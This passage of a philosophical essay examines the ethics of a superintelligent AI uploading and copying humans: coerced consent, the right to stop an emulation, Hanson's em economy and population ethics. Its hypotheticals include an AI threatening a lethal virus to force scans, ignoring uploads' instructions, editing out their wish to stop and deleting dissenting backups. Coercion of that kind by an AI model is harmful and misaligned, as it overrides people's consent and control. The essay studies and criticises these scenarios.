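So far, the AI has had nothing to do with Anna's illness. If she would otherwise die within a month, an offer to scan her is an offer to rescue her. "Better than death" describes the offer fairly, because she would be facing death even if the AI had never existed.

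Now suppose that Anna is 30 and healthy, and that the AI is about to release a virus that will kill everyone who hasn't agreed to a scan. Agreeing may still be her best choice. A robber's victim also does better to hand over her purse than to be shot, but the robber hasn't done her a favour by leaving her alive. Because the AI created the threat to Anna's life, we should judge whether it has benefited her by comparing her life as an upload with the bodily life she would have had without that threat.

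| Why Anna would otherwise die | Life she would have had without the AI | What the scan does for her |
|---|---|---|
| An illness that nobody can cure | One month | Rescues her |
| The AI's virus | About 50 years | Replaces 50 years in her body with a life as an upload |

This applies even if the AI isn't making a threat. If its factories are going to make the Earth uninhabitable and it scans people first, it may not care whether they agree, but it is still the reason they need saving. Emulating them is a better way to treat them than letting them die in the heat, just as a driver who runs someone over should call an ambulance. But it would be odd to credit either the AI or the driver for helping without also counting the harm that made the help necessary.

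Some cases fall between the two. Suppose Anna has cancer, which the AI did not cause. It could cure her but offers only a scan, because uploads take up less space. She is better off than she would be in a world without AI, but worse off than she would be with a decent doctor, because she loses her body for the AI's convenience. Which comparison is fair depends on whether the AI owes her the cure. If curing her would take almost no effort or resources, it seems that it does, at least on the ordinary view that someone who can easily save a life should do so.

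An AI could use ageing to make a similar argument to healthy people. Buben discusses a 43-year-old with perhaps 40 years left who considers having himself preserved now, on the grounds that ageing is also a terminal condition. Buben replies that, given the poor odds of revival, preservation makes most sense as a last resort. An AI could likewise tell Anna at 30 that she is going to die anyway. This is true, but if she refuses today, she keeps the next 50 years and can accept at 80 if the AI is still offering. Death is the alternative to a scan today only if the AI takes those years away from her.

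The right comparison is with Anna's life if the AI had never existed, and uploading isn't necessarily a harm by that standard. If she has 1,000 good years as an upload instead of 50 in her body, she may well be better off. But "it's better than being dead" is no longer a strong argument for uploading, and the comparison has to include her attachment to her body and to people who didn't survive.

### Consent and the right to stop

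Even if the new life is better, Anna may not have consented to it. A man who steals a car and leaves a more expensive one in its place has still taken something without permission. Anna's agreement under the threat of the virus isn't permission either. A patient with gangrene can validly consent to an amputation even though her only other option is death, but her consent would be worthless if the surgeon had infected her leg to get it.

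Treating the scan as medicine, as Cerullo does, gives patients a good deal of protection, because patients can refuse a life-saving operation and can usually stop a treatment they have begun. The right to stop is especially valuable to someone facing a transformative experience. Anna can't fully understand what she is agreeing to before the scan, so her consent would mean more if she could withdraw it once she did.

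A right to end her emulation would also reduce Anna's risk. Ettinger told doubters that if they disliked the future, "they can then destroy themselves, or else climb back into the freezer". Buben similarly argues that worries about adapting to the future hardly affect the wager if suicide remains possible. In the earlier example, a 0.02% chance of a trap cancelled all the benefit. If Anna could leave within a month of deciding that her life was no longer worth living, the trap would mean one bad month instead of 500,000 bad years. At a 0.02% chance, her average loss would be about nine minutes.

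In practice, the right would protect her less than this. Story notes that suicide isn't always easy to carry out, and that some deeply miserable people might be unwilling to die even if they were free to. They might be afraid, or unable to bear leaving someone behind. Others would use the right too soon, during a depression that would have lifted, so a caring AI would have some reason to make them wait.

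A gentler option is for the AI to pause Anna, perhaps until it finds a treatment, much like returning her to the freezer. But the AI would still control her file, so pausing is an escape only if she can trust the AI not to wake her into the same conditions.

Any waiting period would have to be measured in Anna's own time, because at 10,000 times normal speed, one day outside would feel to her like 27 years. The right would also have to cover her backups, since an AI could otherwise delete the copy that wanted to stop and restart one saved when she was happier. And the right would be useless if the AI could edit out her wish to use it.

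The online post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* proposes that customers state in advance what sort of future they are willing to wake up in. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute gave the familiar reply that only a good world would revive anyone. The post expresses less fear of an indifferent world, where life would probably still be worth living, than of a well-meaning one that refused to let people die, as many countries now refuse the terminally ill. An upload could leave similar instructions, for instance that nobody may run her unless she can stop the emulation. A kind but overconfident AI would then know what she wanted. Story's paternalistic virtual world shows why that kind of AI is so worrying.

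Instructions can't bind an AI that chooses to ignore them. A person with a biological body can often refuse food or treatment, and will eventually die regardless. An upload's life has no such limit unless someone builds one in. If the AI controls all the hardware, only the AI can give Anna a way to stop, and it can later take it away. Her right to stop is therefore most secure if she could trust the AI anyway, or if she runs on a computer it doesn't control.

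## Whether an emulated life is better than never existing

Scanning Anna as she is dying may save her life, but running a second copy of her file saves nobody, because the copy would otherwise never have existed. The same is true of any new mind the AI designs. The AI could make billions of these minds, and some people think this would be very good, provided their lives were worth living.

### Hanson's case for trillions of copies

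Hanson (1994) explores what such a world might be like in *If Uploads Come First*, although in his version markets, not a superintelligence, decide how many copies there are. He argues that a few uploads willing to copy themselves and work for low pay would be enough to bring wages down everywhere. Each could copy herself until her copies filled most of the jobs in her trade. Uploads who held out for more would lose their work, and those who disliked copying would become a shrinking share of the population. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with pliable values, who are most likely to repay. Eventually most uploads would be descended from the volunteers willing to work for the least, and would "value life even when life is hard or short".

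Hanson also expects copying to favour uploads who don't much mind the death of a copy that can't earn enough to keep its hardware. They might think of it as we think of forgetting a party because we were drunk. He accepts that each copy would be poorer than the original was, but doesn't count this as a loss, because an upload who copies herself has chosen many poorer copies over one richer self, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

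Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes emulated people, or "ems", who work most of the time for wages close to subsistence. Most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. A commenter on Bayesian Investor's review of the book, also titled *The Age of Em* (2016), guesses that ems typically earn 10% above subsistence.

An em living at subsistence would earn just enough to pay for its hardware, energy and cooling, and Hanson doesn't think such a life would be miserable. He defends this view in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He says that most people in history were poor but didn't live like slaves. Ems would need to work long hours, but they needn't feel pain, hunger or cold, and their surroundings could look luxurious to us. Another participant answered that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who cared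 only about their jobs. Hanson replied that the luxury only has to be a kind that doesn't distract them.

When asked to compare this future with life now, Hanson said it would add trillions of ems with lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that this sounded good to him. The total view supports his judgment, because each new life with wellbeing above zero adds to the total. If each of ten billion humans has 50 units of wellbeing, the total is 500 billion. Ten trillion ems with only 5 units each would add 50 trillion, a hundred times as much. Bayesian Investor points out that, by this reasoning, paying for more happy ems could be a better use of charity than helping today's poor.

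People don't usually judge the future by adding up wellbeing. In the book's chapter *Choices*, Hanson cites a study in which people evaluated possible futures for 2050. They cared mostly about how warm and moral future people would be, and little about population, pleasure or poverty. Anyone defending a future of ten trillion poor workers therefore can't assume that others already accept the total view, though the study doesn't show that the view is wrong.

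The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, doubts that the lives would be as comfortable as Hanson describes. He asks why employers wouldn't threaten ems with the hunger, pain and sudden death that being software lets them avoid. Hanson argues in the book that employers hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and fear of execution motivated them very effectively. An upload running on a superintelligence's hardware couldn't quit either, unless the superintelligence let her.

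Competition might also leave no conscious minds. *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's worry that, in the long run, the minds that earn the most may not be conscious. On the total view, ten trillion such minds would add nothing to total wellbeing.

### Whether wanting to live shows that a life is good

Hanson relies heavily on the copies' own opinion of their lives. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in a post on "Malthusian copying" that selection makes this opinion unreliable. Uploads who want to live will keep copying themselves, whether their lives are pleasant or wretched, while the rest will stop. After many rounds of copying, nearly everyone will want to live, and would want to even if they were miserable.

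Someone's wish to live is evidence that her life is good only if people with good lives are more likely to have that wish than people with bad lives. If 99% of uploads with good lives and 99% of those with bad lives want to go on, then an upload's wish to go on is no evidence that her life is good. An AI could produce the same effect without a market by copying whoever complained least.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, would have been better off never existing, and so would have to wonder whether his own life justified all the suffering that led to it. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred his ancestors' lives to be better rather than more numerous. He said he would happily accept a future without anyone like himself if that prevented a world full of death in which individuals had little choice.

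Hanson is right that many of us think our ancestors' lives were worth living although they were poor, so poverty alone doesn't make a life bad. But evolution would have favoured animals that struggled to stay alive, whether or not they were happy, and our ancestors descended from those animals. If selection makes an upload's wish to live weak evidence that its life is worth living, then our ancestors' wish to live is weak evidence for much the same reason.

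Hanson had also assumed that Armstrong thought his own life worth living. When someone asked how he could know, another participant answered that Armstrong was still alive. Economists call this revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose. A 56-year-old translator in the same discussion couldn't say whether the good in her life had outweighed the bad. She wrote that if someone proposed to create another person to live through it again, she would ask why on earth they wanted to. But she didn't want to die, because she had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and expected dying to be nasty. Another participant knew people who didn't consider their lives worth living, but stayed alive to make the world better.

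The translator had reasons to continue her life that were not reasons to start it. A copy of Anna would wake with all of Anna's attachments and plans, so she too would probably want to keep living, even if the AI had given her very little.

In another discussion of Hanson's scenario, a defender suggested judging ems' lives by whether they want to run faster and have more copies of themselves. But selection would favour those wishes as well. He also proposed evidence that could count against their lives being good, such as finding that owners rather than ems decided who got copied. He pointed out that making miserable workers a bit happier doesn't seem to make them less productive today, so employers might have no reason to keep ems unhappy. This argument is better than one from the wish to live because it concerns how ems would feel, but it gives employers a reason to help only if happier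 ems work at least as well.

### Whether being alive is good in itself

A copy's life may be worth living even if it doesn't go well. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that if we set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". If he is right, an emulated life with more bad than good could still be better than none.

The philosopher Andrew Lee argues against this in *The Neutrality of Life*. He treats the value of a life as the sum *C* + *E*, where *C* is the value of the goods and evils in it and *E* is the value of simply being alive. He then considers how *E* could depend on the length of the life, and finds problems with every plausible answer.

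The simplest answer is that *E* grows steadily. Suppose being alive is worth 1 unit a year, and the contents of an excellent life add 10 units a year. Eighty excellent years are then worth 880 units. Lee describes an empty life with only neutral experiences of grey and no pleasure, desire, knowledge or friendship. At 1 unit a year, that life would be worth more than the excellent one after 881 years. An AI running an emulation at 10,000 times normal speed could complete those years in 32 days, but hardly anyone would prefer the grey life to the excellent one.

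*E* might instead be a fixed bonus that every life receives, however short. The bonus would have to be large to make 73 mildly bad years worth living. It would also outweigh the same total badness squeezed into one minute. Lee calculates that each moment of that minute would be about 38 million times as bad. On this view, an AI could torture a series of new copies for one minute each and claim to have given each a life worth living.

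A compromise is to let *E* grow with length but never pass a maximum, *c*:

*E* = *c* × *t* ÷ (*t* + *n*)

Here *t* is the length of the life in years, and *n* is the number of years it takes for the bonus to reach half its maximum, *c*. If *n* is 73, the bonus is *c*/2 for a 73-year life and *c*/74 for a one-year life. The bonus can then just outweigh 73 years that are each as bad as *c*/146, or a one-year life as bad as *c*/74, which is nearly twice as bad per year. An endless grey life gets a bonus of *c*, which equals the total value of a 73-year life whose contents are worth *c*/2. Raising *n* makes the grey life look even better, while lowering it allows even worse short lives to count as worth living.

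Lee also considers letting the bonus depend on how varied a life is, but then a life full of different mild miseries could qualify for it. A defender of Nagel could make the bonus tiny, but it would then make very few bad lives worth living. Lee concludes that being alive is neutral and that a life is worth living only because of what it contains. If so, an AI can't defend a miserable emulation by saying that the emulation is at least alive. Lee leaves open whether a life with good contents is better for someone than never existing.

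### Whether anyone gains by coming to exist

If existing is better for a copy than never existing, it seems that never existing would have been worse for her. But if the AI had never made her, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. The philosopher John Broome, among others, concludes that existing can't be better for anyone than never existing.

Parfit thought that starting someone's life could be good for her, even if not starting it wouldn't have been worse for her. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz go further, arguing that a person's existence can be better for her than never existing, because once she exists there is someone for the comparison to apply to. The comparison doesn't also have to hold in a world without her, where it would be true of no one. These replies fit what most people think about bad lives. If an AI starts a copy and torments her from the first second,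 it has clearly done something bad to her, even though she would not otherwise have existed. It would be odd if starting a life could be bad for someone but never good for her.

People who never exist aren't poor, because they don't go without anything they need. Hanson therefore overstates his case in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* when he says that a society that limits its population to keep everyone rich means abundance for those who exist and the worst possible poverty for the "not-yet-existing". The copy may still gain by existing, even though nobody loses if the AI never makes her.

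This is why people who hold a person-affecting view can grant that a copy is lucky to exist and still see no reason to make her. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up their position in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, the ten trillion ems in Hanson's future are no reason to prefer it to a future without them.

The best reply comes from choices about whom to create. Suppose an AI can create only one of two possible minds. The first would have a life worth 5 units of wellbeing, and the second, a different individual, would have one worth 50. Whichever it creates, nobody is worse off than they would have been, so a strict person-affecting view gives it no reason to prefer the second. Most people think it should create the second. But if the extra wellbeing counts when the AI chooses between new people, it is hard to say why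 wellbeing shouldn't count when the AI chooses whether to create anyone. Someone with a person-affecting view can answer that the AI has reason to create the mind whose life will go best only if it creates one at all, but she then has to explain why the reason is conditional.

Yudkowsky has an unusual argument for putting existing people first. In *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, he suggests that the universe is probably so large that every possible person exists somewhere. If so, making more people here doesn't give anyone the "gift of existence", and only affects where, and how well, most of them live. He imagines that 99.9% of people live in happy regions. If those regions had ten times as many babies, each with a tenth of the quality of life, the share could rise to 99.99%, but he doesn't think this would be an improvement.

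Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure the argument makes sense. One reader objected that if everyone exists somewhere and that is all that matters, nothing we do can matter. Another pointed out that a superintelligence could emulate people from anywhere in such a universe by working out what they were like, so it would have no special reason to look after those nearby. The second objection is serious for the people an AI has scanned, because they would be hoping it favoured them.

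*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* uses the name "Ignore-Copies view" for the claim that running an exact duplicate of a happy experience on a second computer adds no happiness to the world, because there is no definite answer to how many physical copies an experience has. Yudkowsky similarly asks whether an upload running on three processors in perfect step is one person or three. If the view is correct, an AI would do no more good by running the same pleasant hour a million times than by running it once. It would also do no more harm by repeating an hour of torture, which is harder to believe. The problem mostly wouldn't apply to Hanson's workers, since copies with different jobs soon have different experiences.

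### Happy lives and miserable ones

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose whole life will be agony, but few think it is wrong to decide not to have a happy child. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the asymmetry, and it could be a strong reason against mass copying.

If an AI made a trillion new copies and one in a million ended up in something like Story's trap situations, a million copies would be miserable. Suppose the rest were happy, with 5 units of wellbeing each. On the total view, the happy lives would add up to almost 5 trillion units, so making all the copies would be good unless the miserable lives were worse than about −5 million units each. But if happy lives give the AI no reason to create them, those 5 trillion units don't count in favour of making the copies, while the million miserable lives still count against it.

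Narveson explained the asymmetry by asking who could complain. A miserable copy can complain that the AI made her, but if the AI never makes a happy copy, nobody exists to complain. Johann Frick compares creating people to making promises. You have a reason to keep any promise you make, but no reason to make promises just so you can keep them. In the same way, an AI that creates someone has a reason to make sure her life goes well, but it doesn't have to create people to give them good lives.

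If good lives could never make up for bad ones, though, it would be wrong to have children, since every human generation has included some people whose lives were terrible. A milder version avoids this by allowing good lives to outweigh bad ones when someone wants to create people, without treating good lives as a reason to create anyone. An AI could then make the trillion copies or make none without doing wrong.

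In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that coming into existence is a harm whenever the life contains anything bad at all.

| | If the copy exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | No pain, which is good even though nobody enjoys its absence |
| Pleasure | Good | No pleasure, which isn't bad because nobody misses it |

Never existing is clearly better when it comes to pain. Benatar thinks existing has no real advantage when it comes to pleasure, because the absence of pleasure is not bad for someone who never exists. He compares a man who often falls ill but recovers quickly with a man who never falls ill. The ability to recover quickly is good for the first man, but the second is no worse off without it.

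Critics object that Benatar judges the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure by different standards. If the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit from it, the absence of pleasure could be bad when nobody exists to miss it. If absences matter only to people who exist, neither matters, and the copy's pleasures can outweigh her pains. Benatar's argument also implies that a thousand years of bliss with one pinprick would be worse than never existing. He accepts this, though he thinks the harm would be very small. An AI that could edit out every pain would make the copy's existence harmless by Benatar's standards, but no better than never existing.

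He also makes a separate argument that applies more directly to uploads. He argues that people rate their lives too highly because they tend to remember good things more readily than bad ones and get used to hardship. Together with Armstrong's point about selection, this is a reason to distrust cheerful reports from ems, though it doesn't show that their lives would be bad.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

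The total view has a well-known problem even if nobody suffers. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares a large population of people with excellent lives to a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. If ten billion people have 100 units of welfare each, the total is 1 trillion. If two trillion people have 1 unit each, the total is 2 trillion, so their world is better according to the total view. However good the first world is, a sufficiently large population with barely good lives would have a higher total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

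Emulation makes this less far-fetched. Two trillion biological humans couldn't live on Earth, but Hanson calculated that billions of tiny uploads could live and work in a single high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. An AI with the total view would have a reason to make its uploads' lives worse whenever this freed enough compute to run enough extra people to outweigh the loss. It would probably then replace the uploads with the super-beneficiaries that Shulman and Bostrom describe, which could run on the same hardware.

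Hanson's own scenario may not be an example of the Repugnant Conclusion, because an income 10% above subsistence doesn't have to mean a life barely worth living, and he thinks ems could live well on very little. If he is right, ten trillion of them would be a much more attractive population than Parfit's. But the total view would favor a large enough population of ems even if their lives were barely worth living. Lee adds that if being alive were itself good, the conclusion would become "super-repugnant", because enough lives with more bad than good in them would also be better than any number of excellent ones.

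Defenders of the total view say that we misjudge the larger world because we tend to picture a life barely worth living as a miserable one, though by definition it has more good than bad, and because we can't really imagine the difference between a billion people and a trillion. They also argue that the alternatives have consequences at least as strange.

One alternative is to maximise average wellbeing. But if everyone alive were being tortured at −100 units, adding people at −90 would raise the average, which would count as an improvement. Another is to set a critical level, say 10 units, and subtract it from each new life before adding up the total. A new person with 5 units then counts as −5, so adding many barely good lives no longer makes a world better. But adding a thousand people at 5 units would count as −5,000, while adding ten people at −100 would count as only −1,100. This view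 therefore implies that it would be better to create ten people in agony than a thousand who were mildly glad to be alive, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion.

Philosophers haven't found a theory that avoids all such results, so the total view can't be dismissed merely because it leads to one. But an AI would be reckless to cover a planet with barely happy copies based on that view.

### Whether a copy owes the AI for its existence

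An AI that has given a copy a life worth living may think it is entitled to treat her as it likes, since she would otherwise never have existed. People have used the same argument to defend slavery and meat-eating.

In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple in a society where slavery is legal. They don't plan to have children, but a slave-owner offers them $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave. They accept, have the child and buy a yacht with the money. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the child would never have existed. So the parents haven't made their child worse off, and may even have benefited it, but most people still think they have done something terrible. Kavka explained this by arguing that we must not create a rational being merely as a means to our own ends.

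This wouldn't rule out all copying for profit. The lender who pays for a copy of Hanson's contract lawyer profits from the copy without owning her, and she can find another client. An AI that starts copies of Anna only to answer questions, and gives them no say in anything, is much more like the slave-owner.

The writer Leslie Stephen remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because there would be no pigs if nobody ate them. The campaigner Henry Salt answered this argument for eating meat in his essay "Logic of the Larder" (1914). He first objected that it makes no sense to compare existence with nonexistence, but replies by Parfit and by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz weaken that objection. His better objection was that if bringing an animal into the world counts as a favour it must repay, its owner could justify almost any treatment of it. Salt observed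 that slave-breeders had used the same excuse.

His second objection works even if existence is an enormous benefit. Someone who saves a stranger from drowning deserves her thanks, but he isn't entitled to make her work for him, or to drown her a year later on the grounds that she has had an extra year. A farmer has even less of an excuse for treating a pig this way, since the pig never agreed to anything.

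Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015) apply this to machines in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They imagine an owner who builds a robot with a mind like a human's and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After a couple of years, he wants to kill it and spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. When the robot objects, he calls it ungrateful and says it owes him its whole life. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him to parents who have a child on the understanding that they may kill it whenever it becomes inconvenient. They argue that makers owe their creations more than they owe strangers, because they are responsible for the creations' existence and for much of what they are like.

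Unlike the child and the robot, an upload may remember agreeing to be created. If Anna lets the AI copy her for a year of dull work, the copy will remember agreeing to it. Anna may have seen the decision as a bet on whether she would wake up as the original or the copy. The AI could fairly say that the copy had accepted the terms, which a newborn child never can. That would justify asking the copy to finish a reasonable job, but not keeping her at work for a thousand years after she had changed her mind, just as a contract can't make someone a slave today. If the AI copied Anna without asking, it couldn't claim that the copy had agreed to anything.

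### A cramped life or a good one

An AI that doesn't claim any debt could still say that a poor emulated life is better than no life. To see how much that shows, suppose an AI has a saved copy of Anna and can leave it unrun, give her a cramped life alone in a small grey room with a few books, or give her a good life with friends, interesting work and a garden.

| What the AI does | Value of the life for the copy | Compute it uses |
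|---|---|---|
| Runs nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Runs a cramped emulation | 5 | 1,000 |
| Runs a good emulation | 50 | 1,001 |

The copy's cramped life is worth living, so she is better off than if the AI had never run her. But the AI could have given her ten times as much with 0.1% more compute. Comparing her life only with never existing leaves out this better option, next to which the life she got looks poor.

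The AI can't defend itself by appealing to the total view either. With 1,001,000 units of compute, it could run 1,001 cramped emulations, worth 5,005 units of wellbeing altogether, or 1,000 good ones, worth 50,000. Each good emulation uses only 0.1% more compute than a cramped one, and the total view would favour the cramped lives only if it used more than ten times as much. The AI would then have an argument for them, but that argument would face all the difficulties of the Repugnant Conclusion.

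The case resembles a puzzle in the philosopher Joe Horton's "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017). A building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both of them, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great, but wrong to save only one, because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. It seems to follow that if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither. But that would be absurd, because a child would die just so that you could avoid acting wrongly.

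The AI's choice has the same structure. If giving up 1,000 units of compute is a real sacrifice, it may be permissible for the AI to run nobody. But it seems wrong to run the cramped emulation when the good one needs only one more unit. Should an AI that won't run the good emulation therefore run nobody, even though the copy would have been glad to live in her grey room?

For someone with a person-affecting view, that answer is much less troubling than in Horton's case, because nobody dies if the AI runs nobody. On the total view, the AI should run the good emulation unless it has a better use for the compute, so it was never permissible to do nothing. The puzzle is hardest for people between these positions, who think that existing is a real benefit but that nobody has to provide it. Horton's solution helps them. He suggests that the size of a sacrifice excuses you only if you aren't willing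 to make it. An AI that is willing to use 1,000 units on a cramped emulation can't refuse to use one more because the sacrifice is too large. It ought to run the good emulation, and it can't defend running the cramped one by saying that it would otherwise have run nobody.

The copy also has a stronger complaint than Kavka's slave child. The child's parents could not have given that same child a free life, because they would not have conceived it without the contract. But the AI can run the same saved file in a grey room or beside a garden. On most views the same copy would wake up in either place, so she can say that the AI could have given her a better life and chose not to.

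If the two lives came from different files, the copy in the grey room couldn't say this about the moment the AI started her, but she could say it about every moment since. The AI can open the door to the garden at any time for one more unit of compute. Because she already exists, it can't justify another day in the grey room by pointing out that she might never have existed.
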